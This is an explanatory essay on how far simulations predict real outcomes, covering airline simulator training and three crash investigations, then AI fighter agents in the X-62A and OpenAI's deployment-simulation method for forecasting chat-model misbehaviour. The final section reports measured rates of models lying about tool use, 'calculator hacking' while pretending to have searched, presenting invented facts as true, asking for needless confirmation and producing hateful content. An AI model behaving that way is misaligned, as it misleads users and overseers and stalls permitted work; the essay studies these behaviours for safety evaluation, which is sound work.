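Airbus attributes the decline to regulation, safety culture, training and aircraft technology, but its figures mainly cover technology. It divides jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and better navigation. The fourth, from 1988, brought fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and can block those that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply.

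Over the last ten years, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. Most large airlines trained crews for both generations in simulators throughout that time, so simulators are unlikely to account for the difference. Airbus' *Accident Rates* also reports that fourth-generation jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the decade.

Newer jets may also be safer because of who flies them and how. All three fatal accidents in Boeing's 2025 list involved third-generation aircraft, and two of those were freighters more than 30 years old. Airbus credits fly-by-wire protection with helping to reduce fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91 per cent from the third generation to the fourth. But that figure compares averages over each generation's whole service life, so it also includes the effect of other improvements made after the 1980s.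 Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Warning systems are a more specific explanation. Ground-proximity equipment alerts crews when they are about to fly into terrain, and collision-avoidance equipment signals when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. According to Airbus, fatal crashes into terrain fell by 87 per cent between the second and third generations of jet airliners. Of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025, one was a crash into terrain, one was a mid-air collision, and two had engine failure as their main category. Engines also became more reliable, so crews faced fewer of the failures they practise for.

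Airlines also changed how crews work together. In the 1970s they began to teach crew resource management, which covers how pilots share tasks, speak up about mistakes and use each other's knowledge, and it became standard practice in the 1980s. Airlines also adopted flight-data monitoring, analysing recordings from routine flights to find risky habits, such as approaching the runway too fast, before they cause an accident. *Study Urges Application of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Methods* (Enders, 1993) drew on the experience of more than 25 airlines outside the United States that already monitored flight data this way.

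Nobody can simply divide the improvement among these causes, because several of them work through simulators. Crews use simulators to practise crew resource management and to learn how to respond to terrain warnings. Suppose 100 aircraft were flying towards a mountain in cloud. Warnings alone might save 50, and training alone none, because no crew would know it was in danger. Warnings and training together might save 90. Training would then appear to have saved 40 aircraft if it was introduced after the warnings, but none if it was introduced before them, although the final result would be the same.

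### Why there is no control group

A fair test of whether simulator training reduces accidents would compare similar airlines with and without it, but most major airlines adopted simulators during the same decades. Comparisons between existing airlines are misleading because they differ in too many other ways. For example, airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while the others had 2.55. The audit may explain little of this gap, because the airlines without it fly mainly turboprops, which have about four times the accident rate of jets.

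Even a perfectly designed experiment, in which regulators randomly assigned a new form of training to half the world's jet crews, would take too long. If the training cut fatal accidents from 0.1 to 0.05 per million flights, researchers would need about 940 million flights for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is 28 years of traffic at the 2025 level, and almost as many flights as large jets have made since 1959. If the training prevented only a fifth of fatal accidents, the experiment would take more than 200 years.

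Accidents in which crews made mistakes are also too few for detailed comparisons. In a study of the 12 years ending in 1990, the NTSB found only 37 accidents at major US airlines for which it had conducted a major investigation and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It warned that these were not necessarily representative of all airline accidents.

### Linking simulator results to later flights

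Researchers could learn more by following individual pilots. If those who did badly in the simulator later had more incidents or flew more unstable approaches, simulator results would have some predictive value. The data behind evidence-based training do not show whether this happens, because they do not link each pilot's simulator grades to that pilot's later flying.

One accident does show a direct link between pilots' performance in the simulator and in flight. In May 2017 a chartered Learjet crashed on approach to Teterboro, New Jersey. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *More Training*, the NTSB found that both pilots had problems during the flight that matched some of those noted in their simulator training. The captain did not fly the circling approach properly, and the copilot struggled to control the aircraft. Both had started work after the simulator course without further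 monitoring. The NTSB recommended that charter operators give extra training and oversight to pilots who perform poorly in training.

The simulator had apparently revealed real weaknesses that the operator failed to act on. But investigators looked at these records because the pilots had crashed. To know how well a poor simulator result predicts an accident, researchers would also need to know how many pilots with similar records flew safely for years, and how many with good records crashed.

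Records of pilots' failed flight checks have been hard to assemble. *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker* describes an NTSB recommendation that airlines obtain these records for job applicants. The FAA had replied that a 1996 law on sharing pilot records did not explicitly cover failed checks. Some airlines asked applicants for permission to see the records, but the FAA thought requiring all airlines to ask would be slow and controversial.

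### Loss of control since the new stall training

Stall and upset training might seem to offer a clearer comparison, because US airlines had to introduce it by a fixed date. The FAA published the requirement in November 2013 and gave airlines about five years to comply, according to its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2014).

The change was therefore gradual, and the years after the deadline include the collapse in air travel during the pandemic. The small number of accidents is a bigger problem. Boeing's six fatal loss-of-control accidents in ten years average 0.6 a year worldwide. At that rate, five years without one would have about a 5 per cent chance of occurring even if the training had no effect. Only two of the six involved airlines from North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the region that includes the airlines covered by the US rule. At the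 regional rate, five years without one would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The record so far is compatible with the training having worked very well or having had no effect.

### How many simulator tests a very low accident rate would require

Since accidents are too rare to measure the effect of training, an airline might hope to prove its crews safe in the simulator instead. The arithmetic is discouraging. If the chance of a failure on each trial is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

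e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate when no failures have occurred. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 3/300, or one in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million, roughly the present fatal accident rate of large jets, would take 30 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurred, it would take about 47 million.

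Thirty million flights is about 11 months of airline jet traffic. If each simulated flight lasted an hour and a half, the roughly 1,270 airliner simulators in service in 2018 would have to run day and night for four years to complete that many. The trials would also have to be independent, but thousands of runs by the same few crews would partly repeat those crews' habits, and every run on one simulator would share any error in its model. Even then, the result would apply only to flights in the simulator. If the simulator left out a hazard that destroys one real aircraft in every million flights, 30 million simulated flights without an accident would not reveal it.

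Simulators are more useful when testers skip the uneventful flights and start with the emergency. Suppose service records showed an engine failure on one take-off in 100,000, and 300 crews then handled this failure in the simulator without a crash. The upper bound on the crash rate after an engine failure would be one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives at most one crash from this cause in ten million take-offs. The test needs 300 trials, compared with 30 million if testers simulated ordinary take-offs.

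The shortcut works only if crews perform as well in the aircraft as in the test. When the stall was unannounced in the 2017 experiment by Landman and colleagues, pilots failed three and a half times as often to begin the recovery by lowering the nose. All of them still recovered, but if the chance of a crash rose in the same proportion, it would be three and a half times the estimate from announced tests. Testers would also have to repeat the calculation for every kind of emergency and add up the results. They cannot include an emergency nobody has thought of, and may learn of it only when it happens to an aircraft in service.

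## Accident investigations that examined simulator training and testing

Investigators of a single crash can compare the flight recorder's data with the exercises the crew had practised, which is not possible with an accident rate. In the three cases below, investigators found important differences between the simulation and the flight. Two cases concern crew training, and the third a manufacturer's test of a design.

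### American Airlines Flight 587

In 1996 American Airlines began developing the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, a course on recovering from upsets, although no regulation required it. A review of accidents had found that loss of control was the leading cause of large airliner crashes, and pilots of these aircraft generally had no upset training. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes the course's simulator exercise in detail.

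The instructor told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet, which some instructors specified as a Boeing 747, and warned them about wake turbulence, the swirling air behind an aircraft. When the instructor pressed a button, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other. To make it roll that far, the airline had programmed the simulator so that the control wheel and rudder pedals had no effect until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds. Instructors told the pilots to react quickly, but the pilots did not know that their controls would have no effect at first.

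In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise. On the first attempt, all of them turned the wheel fully and added some rudder. They then tried four prescribed methods, from partial wheel without rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees whichever method they used. The amount of rudder made almost no difference, so a pilot could not learn from the exercise how much was too much.

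The simulator's pedals also moved too far. At 240 knots the real aircraft's pedals should stop at 7.9 degrees, but in the full-rudder attempts they travelled between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. The software modelled the rudder cables as stretchier than the real ones.

#### Six and a half seconds of rudder

On 12 November 2001 Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from John F. Kennedy airport in New York behind a Boeing 747. The first officer, who was flying, had done the course's simulator training four times. The aircraft flew into the 747's wake twice. It was already banked 23 degrees to the left when the second encounter began, and the wake alone would have rolled it only about 10 degrees further. A modest turn of the control wheel could have corrected that.

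The first officer turned the wheel rapidly to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. He then pushed the pedals fully in alternating directions five more times. After 6.5 seconds the tail fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

The rudder, a hinged surface on the fin, swings the nose left or right. The aircraft then moves slightly sideways through the air, which makes it roll. The roll lags behind the pedal, so the aircraft can still be rolling to the right after the pilot has pushed the left pedal. On this Airbus the pedals were also unusually light, and at 240 knots they could move only about 30 per cent as far as they do when a pilot checks them on the ground. The first officer may have thought he was using a third of the available rudder when he was using all of it.

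The reversals increased the sideslip until the load on the fin was about twice the limit for which Airbus had certified it. The NTSB found that the fin had performed as designed. If the first officer had stopped moving the pedals at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

#### How the exercise could have misled him

The exercise taught pilots that wake turbulence could roll an A300 past 90 degrees of bank. In reports to a NASA database, pilots of large airliners who had encountered wake turbulence usually estimated the bank at 30 degrees or less, and never at more than 60. The exercise also let pilots apply full wheel and rudder without the violent response this would cause in flight.

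The order of events in the exercise may also have mattered. The simulator rolled a little one way and then violently the other. In the real aircraft, the first officer's own inputs caused a sharp roll to the right, but a pilot who remembered the exercise could easily have thought the wake was throwing the aircraft back. He would then have responded with full left wheel and rudder, and the next swing would have seemed to confirm that the wake was the cause.

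The NTSB concluded that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to have an exaggerated view of wake turbulence and to learn to use the controls in ways that would have surprising results in flight. In a letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation* (2004), the NTSB called this kind of negative transfer "negative training."

The best evidence for a link came from a captain who had flown a Boeing 727 with the first officer in 1997. When they encountered a wake, the first officer made a series of rapid, alternating full rudder inputs. The captain had never seen a pilot do this and asked him about it. The first officer insisted that the course had taught him to use the rudder that way. But he had attended the classroom part of the course in March 1997 and did not fly the simulator part until November, so he may have picked up the habit from the lectures.

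The lectures encouraged pilots to use the rudder. The course booklet described it as the most effective roll control at high angles of attack, although the instructor in a recorded class recommended only a little, smoothly applied. Pilots elsewhere also used the rudder during recovery, in 11 of the 33 upsets in a study of reports to the NASA database. The first officer was unusual in how violently he used it, and investigators could not determine how much of that came from his temperament, the lectures, the simulator or the light pedals.

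Several people had warned American about the course in 1997. The airline's managing director of technical flight operations wrote to its chief pilot that using the rudder as the main roll control was "exceptionally dangerous". He added that simulators that did not behave like the aircraft at high angles of attack would very probably give pilots false confidence. Representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the FAA called the course excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. The chief pilot replied that American did not teach "rudder first", and the airline added a warning to its training video.

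The objections that the NTSB describes concerned flying technique and simulator accuracy, not the suppressed controls. American's manager of simulation engineering testified that the exercise stayed within valid data and that the airline had not changed the manufacturer's aerodynamic tables. Even if both statements were correct, the exercise was misleading because the simulated aircraft did not respond to the pilot's inputs for several seconds. A regulator that checks a simulator against flight data might not notice this fault, because it was in a lesson that the airline had programmed and appeared only when an instructor pressed the button.

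#### The dispute over blame

Airbus and American argued in public while the investigation was still open. Learmount and Warwick reported in *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident* that Airbus accused American's training course of encouraging dangerously heavy use of the rudder. Airbus pointed out that American had operated the aircraft in all four reported cases of high sideways loads on an A300-600. American blamed the rudder and said that studies commissioned by the NTSB had shown its training to be irrelevant. One of those studies had concluded that the sensitive rudder system could encourage a pilot to overcorrect repeatedly.

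Airbus's comparison would be more informative if it included how many flights American and other airlines had made with the aircraft type. The four cases also had different origins. One, in 1997, began when Flight 903 stalled while levelling off. According to AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007), American accused Airbus of withholding information about the rudder after that flight, but the NTSB found no connection between Flight 903 and the rudder-design issues in the later crash.

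The board's chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, complained that the board had been lobbied more in this investigation than in any other, according to FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*.

The final report gave the probable cause as the separation of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" rudder inputs. It listed the design of the rudder system and elements of American's course, in that order, as contributing factors. The staff draft had listed the course first, but the board's vice chairman proposed reversing the order, and the board voted 3–2 to do so, with Carol Carmody and Richard Healing opposed.

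Carmody wrote that the rudder system had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours of testing and service until a pilot trained on the course flew it. She also noted that the staff had found no example of the first officer using the rudder unusually before that training. The stated reason for the new order was that the board had to look to the future and should therefore pay more attention to the rudder.

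The 16 million hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because pilots rarely use the rudder at high speed and few of those hours would have tested it there. But Carmody was right that a statement of cause should describe what happened and that future risk belonged in the recommendations. The order of the factors changed none of the findings. The Herald's *Pilot error led to crash, board says* reported that Airbus and American still each said the other was more to blame.

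#### Changes to upset training

After the crash, American Airlines stopped presenting the exercise as a take-off behind a heavy jet. Instead, the instructor put the simulator into an upset, froze it while the pilot studied the situation, and then unfroze it so the pilot could recover. Landman, Mol and colleagues later tested a similar paused start in their experiment on stall training. American also taught its A300 pilots how the rudder behaves at high speed. An industry guide to upset recovery added a warning that no situation requires rapid full reversals of the controls.

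The NTSB found similar faults in other airlines' upset courses and asked the FAA to provide guidance on designing such courses. It suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might be better for some of this training because it would be less likely to teach something false. The FAA's 2016 amendment addressed part of the problem by requiring displays that let instructors see when a pilot is using full rudder.

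### Colgan Air Flight 3407

The regional airline Colgan Air taught its pilots to recover at the stall warning, before the wing had stalled, which was normal practice in the industry. Pilots practised with the flaps and landing gear set for cruise, take-off and landing. Each time, they started at 180 knots with the engines idling and held their altitude while the speed fell. When the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall, they called "stall", added power and accelerated.

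According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), Colgan's instructors taught pilots to stay within 100 feet of their assigned altitude while recovering from an approaching stall, as the official test standard had once required. Some of the airline's examiners failed anyone who exceeded that limit, while others treated it as a guide to keeping altitude loss small.

The rule made sense for the exercise. Before the wing stalls, an airliner can usually recover by accelerating on engine power, with little change of pitch. After the stall, drag is so high that the engines may not be able to overcome it, and the pilot has to lower the nose and lose height. Pilots who practised only recoveries before the stall learned that a good recovery loses almost no height, which is untrue once the wing has stalled and the situation is more dangerous.

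The practice differed from a real stall in other ways. Pilots knew the exercise was coming and flew by hand throughout, so they never experienced the autopilot disconnecting as the stall warning began. The syllabus did not include the stick pusher, which forces the nose down. One examiner demonstrated it anyway and said about three quarters of the pilots tried to overpower it.

#### The captain's pull

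On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The crew had switched on a setting for icing conditions that triggers the stall warning at a higher speed. In one set of simulator runs, the setting raised the warning speed from 125 to 142 knots. But the crew had chosen landing speeds for an ice-free aircraft. As the aircraft slowed, neither pilot reacted to the signs on the airspeed display, and the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, activated.

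When the autopilot disconnected, as designed, the aircraft had not stalled, its wings were level, and it had enough speed to recover. Within a second, the captain pulled the control column back. He added some power, but not full power, and kept pulling until the wing stalled. The stick pusher activated three times, and he pulled against it each time, even though this initially took 80 pounds of force. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which increased the minimum speed the aircraft needed to stay in the air. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

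According to Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash*, the NTSB determined that the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker led to a stall from which the aircraft did not recover. The board also listed four contributing factors, which did not include stall training. They were the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their unnecessary conversation during the approach, the captain's poor management of the flight, and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing.

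#### What the board concluded about the training

The NTSB found that the captain's control inputs were inconsistent with his training and consistent with "startle and confusion". It also found that the industry's stall training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall and did not teach the actions needed once a stall had developed. The board did not conclude that the training had taught the captain to pull back on the controls.

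The details support this distinction. He had practised adding power, but the standard recovery did not require a strong pull on the column. Colgan's pilots said that it usually needed some forward pressure, and investigators noted the same when they watched a Colgan instructor and a Bombardier pilot fly the exercises in a simulator.

Another Colgan crew set off the stick shaker unexpectedly on approach to Burlington, Vermont. The captain pushed forward, applied full power and recovered immediately. This shows the airline's training could be enough. The comparison with the Buffalo crash is imperfect, though, because the Burlington captain was already flying by hand and the incident happened after that crash, when Colgan's pilots had particular reason to think about stall warnings.

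The NTSB suggested three reasons the warning might have confused the Buffalo captain. His simulator sessions had never included the icing setting that triggered the warning early, an element of surprise, or a sudden change from autopilot to manual flight. The later experiments with unannounced stalls support the point about surprise.

Investigators also considered whether a training film had misled the crew. The NASA film was meant to teach pilots about icing in general, and part of it covered tailplane stalls, which can occur when ice forms on the horizontal tail. The recovery is to pull back and raise the flaps, which is the opposite of the response to an ordinary stall and close to what this crew did. But the symptoms described in the film were absent, and the captain never mentioned a tailplane stall. The NTSB thought it unlikely that he was deliberately attempting that recovery. It still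 considered the film a source of negative training, because pilots might conclude from it that the Q400 was susceptible to tailplane stalls, which it was not.

The captain had also failed several flight tests in his career. His previous airline had kept detailed notes, including one that he had flown an approach ten knots too slowly. Colgan entered the outcome of each simulator session in a computer and destroyed the sheets with the instructors' grades, so investigators could not find out how well he had done in his stall exercises. Colgan could not easily have seen a pattern either, because the results all ended in a pass.

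#### What others have inferred

The board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted fatigue added as a contributing factor. The captain had spent the previous night in a crew room and had been awake for at least 15 hours. Her colleagues agreed that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but outvoted her two to one because nobody could establish how much it had contributed.

Some later commentators attribute more to the simulator than the NTSB did. Airline Pilot Central's *Stick Pusher Stall Training* says the captain returned to his original training and instincts by maintaining altitude. The aviation site Code7700 argues that pilots have to unlearn years of simulator practice in holding every foot of altitude.

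This explanation is plausible, because a pilot who has failed or nearly failed a check for losing 100 feet may be reluctant to lower the nose close to the ground. But it explains that reluctance better than it explains why the captain pulled back abruptly within a second of the warning, while the aircraft was still under control. The captain died and his grades no longer existed, so there is no direct evidence that he was trying to hold his height, and the board's narrower conclusion is safer.

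#### Changes to stall training

Colgan soon introduced stalls that began during realistic flights with the autopilot on, and demonstrations of the stick pusher. In some demonstrations, the pilot pulled against the pusher to feel its force. The NTSB warned that such exercises could become negative training. They could also take the simulator outside its validated envelope, because Bombardier had supplied no data for the pusher's activation after a stall.

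The NTSB recommended that airlines train crews in full, unexpected stalls in which the autopilot disconnects, and that the FAA set standards for the simulators used for this training. It had made a similar request in 1997, after a DC-8 freighter stalled and crashed near Narrows, Virginia. The crew had practised in a simulator that sank steadily with its nose high, but the aircraft made large rolls and its nose dropped suddenly. The FAA replied in 1999 that data on stalled aircraft would be expensive and dangerous to collect, and of questionable accuracy.

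By 2010, NASA and Boeing had built better stall models from wind-tunnel measurements, and the 50 deaths near Buffalo had drawn the attention of Congress, which passed the training law that year. The FAA's amendment followed in 2016. The FAA also changed its pilot test. According to Airline Pilot Central, the examiner now judges the stall recovery as a whole and should not require the pilot to maintain altitude.

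### Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and on each flight a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was meant to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that keeps the aircraft in balance.

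Boeing had used an engineering simulator to test how pilots reacted to an unwanted MCAS activation. The NTSB described the method in a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Engineers made the simulated stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel beside them turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to this movement whatever its cause, so the engineers did not simulate a sensor failure.

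The pilots in the simulator had one clear symptom to interpret, while the crews on the accident flights had to deal with several. Before MCAS pushed the nose down, the false angle-of-attack reading had already made the captain's stick shaker vibrate from about the moment of take-off, although the aircraft was not stalling. It had also triggered warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS activated again after the crews had corrected the nose-down movement.

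Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, eventually switched off the motor and landed safely. The crews of the two accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

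The test provided some evidence about how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser when nothing else is wrong, but it was a mistake to apply the result to a sensor failure, in which much else was wrong. A more realistic cockpit or a better aerodynamic model would not have corrected this, because the engineers had chosen the wrong starting event.

#### Warnings from the simulator

Boeing also had a less favourable result in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. One slow reaction cannot show how often airline pilots would be as slow, but it was a reason to test many more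 of them under more realistic conditions.

The committee's account also covers a simulator session in November 2016, when Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 told a colleague in a message that MCAS was "running rampant". He was surprised to find it operating at low speed, although Boeing had extended the software to low speeds earlier that year. His lawyer later said that the simulator had not been working properly, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of deceiving the FAA. Whether or not the simulator was faulty, the episode illustrates a difficulty in testing an unfinished design. Unexpected behaviour may come from the design or from the simulation, and testers can be tempted to blame the simulation.

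#### The trim wheel

The training simulators had a separate fault. If pilots switch off the stabiliser's motor, they have to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned trim wheel. At high speed, with the stabiliser far out of position, air forces can make the wheel extremely hard to turn. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but could not turn the wheel. They had left the engines at take-off power, and the increasing speed made the wheel harder to turn. They then appear to have restored electrical power to the stabiliser, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

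In May 2019 *The New York Times* reported that 737 MAX simulators did not reproduce the force needed on the wheel under such conditions. Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected the software. A pilot trained in an uncorrected simulator could have learned the right procedure but badly underestimated the strength and time it required. Boeing found the error only after the second crash, so the main risk was to pilots who might have retrained on the same simulators.

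#### Disagreement and redesign

Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that these commands were part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Both positions can be partly right, because a design can depend on a response that is possible in principle but that many crews would fail to produce under pressure.

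The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing consider all the alerts that could accompany such a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots. By the time the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. The FAA also required simulator training for 737 MAX pilots, which included responding to a false angle-of-attack reading and turning the trim wheel by hand. Before then, pilots moving from the older 737 had needed only a short computer-based course.

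### From one crash to a failure rate

Accident investigators can show how a simulation might mislead people, often in enough detail to correct it. American could stop suppressing the controls in its simulator, and Boeing could correct the simulated force on the trim wheel, without knowing how many pilots the faults had affected. The evidence is strongest where investigators can repeat the simulation and compare it with the flight recorder data. It is weaker about what a pilot was thinking, which is why the NTSB wrote "could have caused" about Flight 587.

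An accident report cannot show how often the same thing happens. American Airlines had about 10,800 pilots in early 2002, not counting those it acquired with Trans World Airlines, and its upset course was part of their normal training. One American pilot broke off an aircraft's tail, but nobody knows how many others pressed the rudder too hard in a wake without damage, or how many recovered from a real upset because of the course.

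Crashes also give a biased sample of pilots' responses, because investigators examine few of the flights in which a crew recovers and lands normally. The NTSB listed three other accidents in which crews had pulled back or failed to lower the nose in a stall, but these don't show that most pilots do this. Investigators looked closely at the Burlington recovery because of the crash near Buffalo, and the Lion Air flight that landed safely became widely known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

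## AI systems compared in simulation and in real use

Accident investigators have to work backwards from the few flights that went wrong. An AI developer can also use a simulation to forecast how a system will behave, then put the system into use and count how often the forecast behaviour occurs. OpenAI has done this with its chat models. A US military programme had earlier moved AI pilots from simulators to a real aircraft, but it published much less about how closely their behaviour in the simulators matched their behaviour in the aircraft.

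### AI pilots in the X-62A

In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the setting as a high-fidelity simulation that used a model of the F-16's flight dynamics. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who was also flying a simulator.

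In December 2022, AI agents from four teams flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, over several days with a safety pilot aboard. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he thought normal for a first move from simulation to real flight.

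The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily over the course of 21 flights up to September 2023, changing more than 100,000 lines of code. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the agents had to fly so that engineers could check how the simulator differed from the aircraft. The team could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

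The number of changed lines does not measure the simulator's error, because engineers may have made many of the changes to add manoeuvres or improve tactics. Readers could judge the simulator only if DARPA published records of the agent flying the same manoeuvre in the simulator and in the aircraft, like the comparisons in a training simulator's qualification test guide.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during these fights. Separate software also kept the aircraft within set flight limits and away from collisions. The flights show that agents developed in simulators can fly a real fighter after repeated correction and with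 strong protection. How an agent would have done if the Air Force had relied on the simulator alone remains unknown from these flights.

The X-62A's combat flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* programme page, and the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the aircraft that May. The Air Force also began converting six more F-16s for tests of autonomous flight. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In 2024 the head of the Air Force's test pilot school said there was no civil or military route for certifying a machine-learning agent to control an aircraft.

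### How OpenAI replays conversations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a much fuller comparison. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company takes conversations that users have had with an existing model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

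1. Researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the old model, Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model, X, writes one reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions for each. An AI grader then counts how often each kind occurs, and these rates are the forecast.
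5. After releasing X, the researchers apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the rate of a misbehaviour when model X answers conversations taken from model Y, and r(X) for its rate when X is in use. r(X→Y) is a good forecast of r(X) if the two are close. Suppose GPT-5.4 answered 200,000 messages from conversations with GPT-5.2, and the grader flagged 40 replies. Then r(5.4→5.2) would be 20 per 100,000. If the rate in use were 30 per 100,000, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.5.

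A flight simulator has to imitate everything around the pilot, whereas this method uses messages from real users and generates only the last reply. The user cannot respond to that reply, so the method cannot follow a conversation that the new model would have steered differently. In the researchers' early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It used only conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models, with identifying information removed. It excluded business accounts, coding tools and any conversation with an attached file, so the results do not cover all the ways people use the models.

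### Forecasts and observed rates

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some concerned forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
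| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it greatly underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

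OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and observed rates of misbehaviour for three model releases. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rate. Across 60 pairings of a kind of misbehaviour with a model release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will produce a high correlation. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

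#### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They could do this for nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, which gave 27 cases. The observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

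Three of the hard prompts' six failures concerned extremist content. None of the four models produced any in response to the hard prompts, so the tests predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. These are still real failures, because a test that every model passes cannot show that one of them is worse. But on the other forbidden content, the simulation scored nine out of ten and the hard prompts seven, a difference of only two cases.

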